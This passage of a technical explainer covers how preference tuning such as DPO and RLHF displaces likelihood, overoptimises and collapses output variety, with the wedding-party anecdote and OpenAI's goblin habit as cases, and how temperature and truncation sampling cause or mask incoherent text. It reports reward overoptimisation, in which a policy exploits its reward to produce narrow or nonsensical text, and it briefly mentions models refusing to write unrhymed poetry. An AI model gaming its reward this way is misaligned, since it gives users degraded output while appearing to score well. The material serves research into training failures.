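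Displacement is riskier for tasks with few good answers. Advice about basil can be worded in thousands of acceptable ways, while most changes to a mathematical solution make it wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as one reason several earlier studies found that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning.

### Longer training and worse answers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* traced how overoptimisation develops without a reward model by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. With low values of β, which let the policy move further from its starting point, most runs of the largest model performed best after only a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately.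 For models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward showed which versions wrote better summaries.

IPO was the least prone to overoptimisation. Its loss is (margin − 1)², which rises again once the margin passes 1, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. But IPO's loss still depends only on the margin, and Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

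In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs, using Reddit summaries from a public dataset and a β of 0.01. GPT-4o preferred the tuned model's summaries to the untuned model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen summaries that had become less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three. Quality and probability fell together, but this alone doesn't show that one caused the other. GPT-4o judged overall quality, so the figures don't show how many summaries had become incoherent.

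### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add a likelihood term that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen response likely. If we subtract 0.1 · log π(chosen) from the DPO loss, the total in the example starts at 5.69. It rises to 6.13 if both log-probabilities fall as before, and drops to 4.13 if that of the chosen response rises to −40, whereas the DPO loss alone is the same in both cases.

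Pal and colleagues proposed an early method of this type, DPO-Positive, in 2024. They had seen the chosen responses become less likely and suspected that pairs differing in only a few words were the cause. Their method adds a penalty to the DPO loss to counter this, and the developer has to choose the penalty's strength. The approach has some theoretical support. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) lists DPO with a supervised term among the methods whose guarantees require the data to cover a good policy but not everything the model could write.

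A second remedy is to remove the comparisons that cause the most displacement. Razin and colleagues score each pair by how similar its two responses are inside the model. They add up the model's internal vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They tested this score by training models on separate sets of 512 pairs. The chosen responses' probability fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a measure, did not predict displacement.

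In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. It also raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term and training on all the data did. The drawback is that most of the data goes unused. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals dropped again beyond that.

Developers can also use on-policy pairs, which compare responses that the current policy wrote. These pairs are less likely to contain rejected responses that the model would almost never produce, and pushing down a likely response spreads probability instead of squeezing it. Like fresh comparisons for a reward model, they can also include the policy's own gibberish as rejected text. A fixed dataset may never contain that gibberish, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025)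 points out that DPO then has no preference signal for it.

But the pairs in the refusal experiment were on-policy, and the refusal rate still collapsed. Two samples from one model tend to resemble each other, and similar pairs cause the most displacement. When Razin and colleagues switched to responses from a varied set of other models, labelled by people, the chosen responses became more likely and refusals did not drop. On-policy sampling counteracts squeezing but can worsen the displacement caused by similar pairs, so combining it with filtering makes sense.

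Pipano and colleagues instead change the loss itself. Their method, SquaredPO, divides the log ratio in the implicit reward by the ratio π/π_ref. With β at 0.1, if the chosen response keeps its probability and the rejected one becomes 20 times less likely, the margin is already about 6. Ordinary DPO would need a change of 60 nats for the same margin, so SquaredPO's loss levels off after a much smaller change. Over four epochs, its win rate against the untuned model stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. This is far better than DPO's 34.7%, but it also means the tuning brought almost no improvement. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for their own method.

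Fisch and colleagues reintroduce an explicit reward model and train the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two responses matches the difference between the reward model's scores. This target is finite, and overshooting it raises the loss. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased comparisons and better on biased ones. However, the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes, including any high scores for nonsense in the training pairs.

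With suitable data, DPO can even stop a model from producing degenerate text. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) applied it to three kinds of request on which a deployed model often fell into loops, using training data with passages repeated 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The share of looping answers fell from 13–30% to 0% for the first kind, from 60% to 2% for the second and from 45% to 0% for the third. Each test had only 25 to 30 cases, and they covered the same problems that the training had targeted.

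## Can the distribution collapse while the text stays fluent?

A model can write only correct, sensible sentences and still write much the same thing every time. The best-known example is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, retold in janus's post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). OpenAI had accidentally overoptimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever story the GPT model had to continue, it ended up describing a wedding party. The plot usually reached the wedding in a reasonable way, but at least once the model closed the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

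Someone who read only one of these continuations would have found little wrong with it. The reward probably explains why every prompt led to the same ending. A sentiment model scores how positive a text is, not whether it fits the preceding story, so the same event can score highest for every prompt. A reward model for helpful answers scores each response together with its prompt, so collapse is more likely to produce one stock answer per question than one answer to everything. The anecdote illustrates fluent collapse but doesn't measure it, because it is second-hand and the prompts all came from a collection of fiction.

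### The dispute over text-davinci-002

Most of the post is about text-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered to developers in 2022. When janus asked it "are bugs real?", it replied almost every time that there is no one answer to this question, often giving its next token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the older, untuned model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. When janus changed words in the middle of the answer about bugs and let the model continue, it usually returned to nearly the same closing sentence.

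In the post's original title, janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference tuning that uses a reward model. Eleven days later, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to a comment on the correction, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top rating.

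This doesn't fully rule out RLHF as a cause. Another commenter had asked Jan Leike of OpenAI which models wrote those top-rated outputs, and he said they were a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned to imitate their narrow range of outputs.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a counter-analysis from the company where janus had worked, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not settle on 97. Across several prompts for random numbers, the untuned model's choices were not consistently more spread out than those of the tuned models. The post argues that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. But a KL penalty with a low β does little to preserve variety. The post covers only a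 handful of prompts, and its conclusions are tentative.

A commenter objected that the counter-analysis measured the wrong thing, the entropy of the next token. This entropy is the average of −log(probability), and it is higher when the probability is more spread out. The wedding-party policy might have had ordinary entropy at each token, because a story can reach a wedding in many ways.

The basil question shows that entropy can be a misleading measure of how much a policy's advice varies. Suppose one policy always gives the advice "Stand the stems in a glass of fresh water", but chooses at random between "stand" and "place", "stems" and "stalks", "glass" and "jar", and "fresh" and "cool". It has 16 equally likely answers and an entropy of 4 × ln 2, or 2.77 nats. A second policy has only two fixed answers, the glass of water and the damp cloth, and gives each half the time. Its entropy is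 0.69 nats, a quarter of the first policy's, even though it gives two different pieces of advice and the first policy gives only one.

### Variety within and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They tuned Meta's open model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and compared three versions: the SFT model, the same model with best-of-16 sampling, and a model trained further with PPO and a KL penalty (β = 0.05).

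To measure variety within a prompt, they drew 16 summaries of the same post, scored how much these differed, and averaged the result over 500 posts. To measure variety across prompts, they took one summary of each post and scored how much those differed. A policy that gives each prompt its own fitting answer, but the same one every time, would score low on the first measure and high on the second. The wedding-party policy would score low on both.

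The comparison covered differences in wording, meaning and logic. For a single prompt, the RLHF model's summaries varied much less than the SFT model's in wording and meaning. Across different prompts they also varied less, but by a much smaller margin. The logical measure, which counts how often sentences from two outputs contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference between the models.

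Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model, yet its summaries varied across prompts at least about as much as the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain the loss of diversity. However, best-of-16 sampling shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 nats from the base model's, and reinforcement learning often shifts it much further. The two methods might differ less at the same KL divergence.

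A stronger KL penalty made the summaries worse, as expected, but also less varied within a prompt. In theory, a strong enough penalty brings the best policy back to the SFT model, including its variety. So either the penalties in the test were too weak for that, or training had not reached the best policy.

GPT-4, used in place of human judges to compare quality, clearly preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the SFT model's, including on news articles, which neither model had trained on. Kirk and colleagues also tried their diversity measures on models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences. They suspect that the measures, designed for short outputs, work poorly on longer answers.

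### Stock phrases in long answers

Ordinary counts of distinct phrases can miss repetition across longer answers to the same prompt. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) had untuned models and their RLHF versions answer each of 80 prompts 100 times. They adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of phrases overall. The most common ten-token phrase for a prompt still appeared in 60% of the RLHF models' responses on average, and about a quarter of the responses shared a 25-token phrase, roughly a sentence.

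These repeated phrases, which the researchers call anchor spans, tended to come in the same order, with freer text in between. For example, the answers to a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript had nearly the same structure. The untuned model's answers had no such shared structure.

The RLHF models were also very confident on their own text, giving their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the untuned models. If the most likely token had a probability of exactly 0.9 at every step, the same 25-token sequence would appear in 7% of samples. At 0.7, it would appear in about one in 7,500. On text written by people, however, the RLHF models were slightly less confident than the untuned ones, so a developer who measured confidence only on human text would miss the collapse.

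The tuned models had become worse at predicting web pages, scientific papers, news and even the kind of chat data that assistants train on. Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on each type of text, and the RLHF models still predicted it less well. The lost ability was evidently not easy to restore, at least with the amount of training they used.

They propose that narrowness helps a model stay coherent. An untuned model that samples a bad token continues from the mistake and can drift further off course, whereas a model that keeps returning to familiar phrases can roughly predict what comes next and recover. This is plausible, but the experiments show only that coherent long answers and anchor spans occur together. They also compared untuned models with finished assistants, so they cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the supervised fine-tuning before it.

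### Which training stage narrows the output?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages. Olmo 3's developers released three 7-billion-parameter versions built from the same untuned model. Think was trained to reason step by step before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero was trained without SFT or DPO. For 15 tasks, the researchers drew 16 responses per prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows, in percentage points, how much of the untuned model's variety each stage removed or restored.

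| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended up about equally narrow but lost their variety at different stages. Think's SFT data consisted of reasoning and answers from only two other models, and imitating them removed most of the variety at once. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources, which left more for DPO to remove. (The reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards, so DPO is the only preference tuning in the table.)

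Karouzos and colleagues therefore point to the training data more than the method. Their evidence is only suggestive, since Think and Instruct differed in several ways and Instruct's SFT began from the Think model. They did rule out reasoning before the answer as the cause of the sameness. When they made the Think models answer without reasoning, accuracy fell on harder tasks, but the answers became no more varied overall.

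Training mainly reduced variety in meaning. On a story-writing task, Think's score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in wording variety could be because the untuned model produced repetitive text when sampled at a lower temperature than its developers recommend. Even so, a developer who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

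*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) places the loss differently. Two families of open models wrote very short stories at each stage of training, and the study measured how well an unrelated, untuned model could predict them. After SFT, OLMo-2's stories were 9% less surprising per token to that model, and Zephyr's were 25% less surprising. DPO did not add to this drop. But the stories became more predictable to their own family's finished model after SFT, and again after DPO. DPO apparently moved each family's stories towards a style of its own that was no more predictable to the outside model. Predictable stories can still differ from one another, so this is only indirect evidence of collapse.

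*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In one test after preference tuning, 40% to 79% of the questions received answers that all meant the same thing. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can leave a model's output either less varied or more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the data.

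These results are compatible if each stage pulls the model towards its own data or reward and can only remove variety that is still there. DPO would then look harmless after narrow SFT and harmful after broad SFT. RLHF and fine-tuning can each narrow a model, and a model often goes through both, although people in the early debate over text-davinci-002 treated them as rival explanations.

### The taste for typical text

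Preference data may favour sameness even when labellers judge carefully. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this typicality bias. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, labellers tend to prefer responses to which an untuned model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this bias, just as it doesn't remove a taste for flattery.

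The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what such a bias does. Suppose the reward is q(y) + α · log π_ref(y), where q(y) is the quality of the response and α is the strength of the taste for typical text. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

If two answers are equally good, the bias raises the reference model's odds between them to the power 1 + α/β. The two basil answers start at odds of 1.5 to 1, which become about 2.3 to 1 when α and β are both 0.1, and about 90 to 1 if β is lowered to 0.01.

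The same bias makes gibberish less likely, because the reference model rarely writes it. Suppose a sensible answer is 600 times as likely as a nonsensical one under the reference model. With α equal to β, the bias alone raises that ratio to 360,000. A bias toward typical text can therefore narrow a policy's range of answers while keeping them coherent.

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge responses, and a judge with narrow taste could make the problem worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested this by asking judges which of two stories was better. Training raised each judge's preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point, if at all. Because the test used only ten story prompts, they could not rule out a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

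Sometimes the narrowness comes directly from the training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

One remedy for typicality bias is to change the prompt, which requires no further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, describes a user asking the model for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Karouzos and colleagues doubt that changes made after training can solve the problem alone, but they tested switching off the model's reasoning, not this kind of prompt.

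### OpenAI's goblins

A reward can also make a single verbal habit common in a model's otherwise normal text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4.

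The increase was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions required playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The reward was meant to favour playfulness, and mentioning goblins was an easy way to be playful. OpenAI doesn't explain whether this reward came from human comparisons, but the mechanism would be the same with any reward for style.

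OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. If developers then use highly rewarded outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the next model can learn the habit as part of normal writing and repeat it even more often. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with other suspicious creatures such as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

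In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its programming assistant.

Goblins in metaphors are a much milder problem than a wedding in every story. OpenAI mostly published relative increases, which don't show how often an ordinary user saw one, and a recurring word does not mean that whole answers had become alike. But the case shows how hard it is to notice a model's output narrowing while the text stays fluent. OpenAI contrasts it with faults that show up as a falling test score or a spike in a training metric. A single goblin was harmless, and the pattern was visible only across many responses.

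### When is a narrow distribution a fault?

For many questions, users want a narrow range of answers. A sum has only one correct answer. Even a model that assigns a claim 80% probability should reply "probably" every time, instead of "yes" to four users and "no" to the fifth. Some of the variety in an untuned model's answers also comes from mistakes, and losing those is an improvement.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all responses and then among only the correct ones, to distinguish the loss of mistakes from the loss of good alternatives. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss in variety remained among correct answers, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong programs. The share was 38% on another programming test, 57–64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. The same training can therefore remove mostly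 errors on one task and mostly good alternatives on another.

A lack of variety can be a disadvantage even when there is only one right answer. Self-consistency, or majority voting over several samples, raised the untuned model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 24%, but Think's by only 0.4%. Think already solved 93% of these problems on the first try, so it had little room to improve. Two versions that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems provide a fairer comparison. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15% from voting, while the other gained 7%. On questions designed around common misconceptions, voting made every model worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

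Stories and contested questions have many good answers, so a loss of diversity is harder to justify there. In the story-writing task, 16 samples from the untuned model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 from Think or Instruct. Yet an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Each reader gets a better story, but it is nearly the same story that many others get. A reward model that scores one response at a time cannot detect this repetition. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview of the problem, argues that mode collapse cripples creative writing, and mentions models that refuse to write poetry without rhymes.

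Rewarding originality to counter the collapse could bring incoherent text back. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked model judges which of two texts was more creative, no post-trained judge reliably chose a story over the same words in random order. One chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. All the judges passed the same test when asked which text was better.

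## How does this differ from sampling at high temperature?

A developer whose model tells every user much the same story can raise the temperature to get more variety without further training. If the temperature is too high, the stories become incoherent and can look just like the output of a failed tuning run. The cause is different, though, because tuning changes the logits that the model computes, while temperature only changes how the program samples tokens from them.

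### How temperature lifts the tail

The program divides every logit by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the result is the model's own distribution. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits, and as T approaches 0 the program always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. A higher temperature narrows the gaps.

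Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. At some point in a text, the best token has a logit of 10, nine reasonable alternatives each have a logit of 7, and the other 49,990, which make no sense there, each have a logit of −5.

| Temperature | Best token | Nine alternatives | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 89.0% | 11.0% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 68.3% | 30.6% | 1.0% |
| 1.3 | 42.0% | 37.6% | 20.5% |
| 1.5 | 22.3% | 27.1% | 50.6% |
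| 2 | 3.3% | 6.6% | 90.2% |

At T = 1.5, the best token is still about 22,000 times as likely as any single tail token. The tail gets half the probability only because it has so many tokens.

The small risk of drawing a tail token also adds up over a long text. At T = 1, a hundred independent draws from this distribution would include at least one tail token about 65% of the time, compared with 0.2% at T = 0.7. Real distributions change with every token and their tails fade gradually, so the temperature at which text breaks down differs from model to model.

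### What one bad token does to the rest

A tail token affects every later prediction, because it becomes part of the text the model predicts from. Suppose an answer about basil has reached "Stand the stems in a glass of" and the program draws "Genoa". The model must now continue "a glass of Genoa", which resembles little in its training data. Its next predictions are likely to be less reliable, which makes another odd token more likely.

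Pretraining does not prepare a model to continue its own mistakes, because the model always predicts the next token of an existing text. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. Reinforcement learning differs because the policy trains on text that it wrote itself. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that exposure bias makes errors accumulate and lowers the quality of the generated text. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) attributes the accumulation of errors to the inability to revise tokens after they are drawn, and proposes a sampling method that goes back and redraws recent tokens.

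*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts a well-known argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that if each token has a probability e of being an error, a text of n tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, this probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000.

The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be an error and that any error ruins the text. The formal model in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) likewise assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that if errors compounded uniformly, several samples would produce several failures, and the most common answer would be no more accurate than a single one. In practice, majority voting often improves accuracy. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) also says that Claude models often recover well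 from isolated mistakes. So a single tail token need not ruin a text, and the text probably starts to break down when such tokens come faster than the model can recover from them.

### Loops at one extreme, drift at the other

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) first described how the choice of decoding method can make a sound model produce bad text, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method.

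Methods that look for the most probable text produced loops. With greedy decoding, 74% of the passages ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.3% of human passages. Beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel, ended in a loop 29% of the time. In one example it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

Loops continue because each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including randomly chosen ones. Human text rarely stays with the most predictable words for long, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

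Sampling from the full distribution at T = 1 almost never caused loops, but the text drifted into nonsense. A news story about English-speaking unicorns turned into one about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge." Under the model, these passages were much less probable than human writing (a perplexity of 22.7, against 12.4). Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens whose combined probability the model overestimates. They conclude that the text becomes incoherent because the model samples too many unlikely tokens and then has to continue from them.

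GPT-2 drifted without any increase in temperature, when sampled from its unaltered probabilities. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 and sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens stopped the drift, but about 9% of passages then ended in loops. Loops and word salad do not prove that tuning has damaged a model, because an untuned model can produce either at the wrong settings.

### Cutting off the tail

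Truncation methods remove unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, but the number of sensible tokens varies with context. There is about one after "The capital of France is" and there may be hundreds after "She opened the", so any fixed k is too large in some places and too small in others.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The set is smaller when a few tokens hold most of the probability. With p at 0.95, GPT-2's text came close to human text in how predictable it was and how rarely it got stuck repeating itself.

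*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduces min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. In the paper's example, the model has to supply the word "light" in a sentence about rainbows and refraction. The word's probability falls from 98.3% at temperature 1 to 34.4% at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, top-p still allows "a" and "moisture", whereas min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

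The next table applies common settings of each method to the 50,000-token example at T = 1.5.

| Method, applied after temperature | Tokens kept | Probability of a tail token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50.6% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | about 45,000 | 48.0% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 40 | 0.06% |
| Min-p, fraction = 0.05 | 10 | 0% |

Top-p hardly helps here if the program applies it after the temperature. The temperature has moved half the probability into the tail, so top-p has to include some 45,000 tail tokens to reach 95%. If the program applies top-p first, top-p filters the original distribution and keeps nine sensible tokens and none from the tail. The same settings can therefore produce coherent or incoherent text depending on the order of the two steps.

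Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 keeps a token if its logit is within T × ln 20, or about 3.0 × T, of the highest. The tail in the example is 15 below the highest logit, so min-p excludes it until the temperature reaches about 5. The rule can also be too strict. At T = 1 the cutoff is 2.996, so min-p excludes the nine alternatives, which are exactly 3 below the highest logit, and leaves only one token to choose from.

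Some newer sampling methods keep the same set of candidate tokens at any temperature. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest, and dividing all logits by the temperature T does not change which tokens qualify. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) tested another such method at T = 10, and a judge model still preferred the method's responses to greedy ones in 52.8% of comparisons.

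### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Mistral 7B at temperature 1.5 answered 18.4% correctly with min-p, 0.7% with top-p and none without truncation. At temperature 0.7, it scored about the same with min-p (35.2%) as with top-p (36.1%).

On GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, min-p scored 24.6% at T = 3, while top-p scored 0.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so although min-p kept the model's answers readable at that temperature, they were no better than guesses.

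Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and rejected the claim. The human evaluation had omitted the scores for plain sampling, which were a third of those collected. Schaeffer and colleagues included these scores and compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. After correction for multiple tests, min-p was significantly better in only one of the twelve comparisons. More participants said they preferred plain sampling than said they preferred min-p.

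They also ran GSM8K on models from four families at 31 temperatures, trying an equal number of settings for each method. The best scores with min-p were then mostly indistinguishable from those with other methods. With a second prompt format, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models.

Nguyen's team responded with a new human study, in which min-p won under some conditions. But min-p scored lower in those conditions than at other settings, so someone looking for the best text would not choose those conditions.

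In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He tested thirteen open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10.

In the models that lost accuracy, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while wrong answers did not increase. Of the Llama-3.1 responses that hit the limit, a labelling model judged every one it checked at temperature 1.3 to be degenerate, whereas those at 0.7 were coherent but too long.

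Truncation helped where the text had broken down. At temperature 1.3, the best method for each of the fragile models tested restored accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7. For models that kept their accuracy, no method clearly improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per test, the data are consistent with a gain of up to 9 points.

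Min-p's gains at high temperature are real, but a lower temperature would have avoided the damage that min-p repairs. The one comparison that held up after the correction by Schaeffer and colleagues was with plain sampling at T = 3, which fits this account. Most vendors set the default temperature between 0.6 and 1.0, where twelve of the thirteen models La Rosa tested kept their accuracy. He tested only small models on questions with one correct answer, so his results don't show whether min-p makes stories more varied.

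### When the weights themselves prefer nonsense

Raising the temperature increases the entropy of the next-token distribution without changing the model's weights. The sensible tokens are still the most likely, so lowering the temperature immediately makes the text coherent again.

Preference tuning changes the model's weights, which changes the order in which it ranks tokens. The next table shows the result at each temperature if tuning raises the logit of one tail token in the example from −5 to 12.

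| Temperature | Overrated token | Ten sensible tokens | Rest of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93.9% | 6.1% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 83.5% | 16.4% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 45.8% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

Lowering the temperature now makes nonsense more likely. Raising it makes the overrated token less likely, but also raises the probability of the rest of the tail. The combined probability of the ten sensible tokens peaks at about 28%, near T = 1.4. Truncation cannot help either, because top-k, top-p and min-p always keep the most likely token, here the overrated one. *Straight to the Gradient* (Lin, Han and Joty, 2021) similarly objects that truncation, as a cure for repetition, leaves the model's faulty probabilities uncorrected.

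Temperature can exactly undo a change that multiplies every logit by the same positive factor. If tuning had doubled every logit, sampling at T = 2 would restore the original distribution, because exp(2zᵢ/2) = exp(zᵢ). In the original example, doubling gives logits of 20, 14 and −10. The best token would then have a probability of 97.8% at T = 1 and return to 68.3% at T = 2. But no temperature can reverse a change that moves one token from the bottom of the order to the top, because dividing all logits by the same positive number never alters their order.

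Preference tuning does not scale all logits by the same factor. Doubling the logits would raise the probability of the most likely token on all text, but the tuned models that Li and colleagues studied were more confident only on their own text. A higher temperature may therefore make a collapsed policy's answers more varied, but it will not restore the distribution from before tuning.

The two failures are harder to tell apart when the damage is mild. If tuning has given nonsense tokens a modest probability without making them the most likely, lowering T will hide the fault. Tuning can also change how well a model performs at high temperature. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a pretrained base but differ in later training. In La Rosa's test, Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. The study did not identify which part of the training made the difference.

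### Temperature and β

T and β are easy to confuse because each is a positive number that divides something inside an exponential. But β applies only during training, whereas T applies during sampling, and anyone running the model can change it between responses.

They also divide different things. In the best policy under a KL penalty, β divides only the reward. If we could apply a temperature to whole responses drawn from that policy, their probabilities would be proportional to

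π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y)/(β·T))

so T divides the reward and the reference model's log probability alike. Raising T weakens the pull of the reward, but it equally weakens the reference model's preference for fluent text.

The three basil answers show how much this matters. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of nonsense from 5.4% to 76.3%. If someone tries to compensate by sampling whole answers at T = 2, the share falls only to 56.2%. Doubling T halves the influence of the inflated reward, but it also makes the nonsense less unlikely under the reference model. (Real programs apply temperature to each token, which is not quite the same as applying it to whole answers.)

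### Faults in serving

A model with sound weights and sensible settings can still produce gibberish if the machines running it compute incorrectly. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT gave users nonsense for hours, including made-up words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the problem to a bug introduced by an optimisation. The inference kernels, small programs that do the model's arithmetic, gave wrong results in certain configurations of graphics processors, and the model chose "slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens.

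One reply in *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, a forum thread about the explanation, compared the possible effect to that of a higher temperature. A reader could hardly distinguish the two from the text alone.

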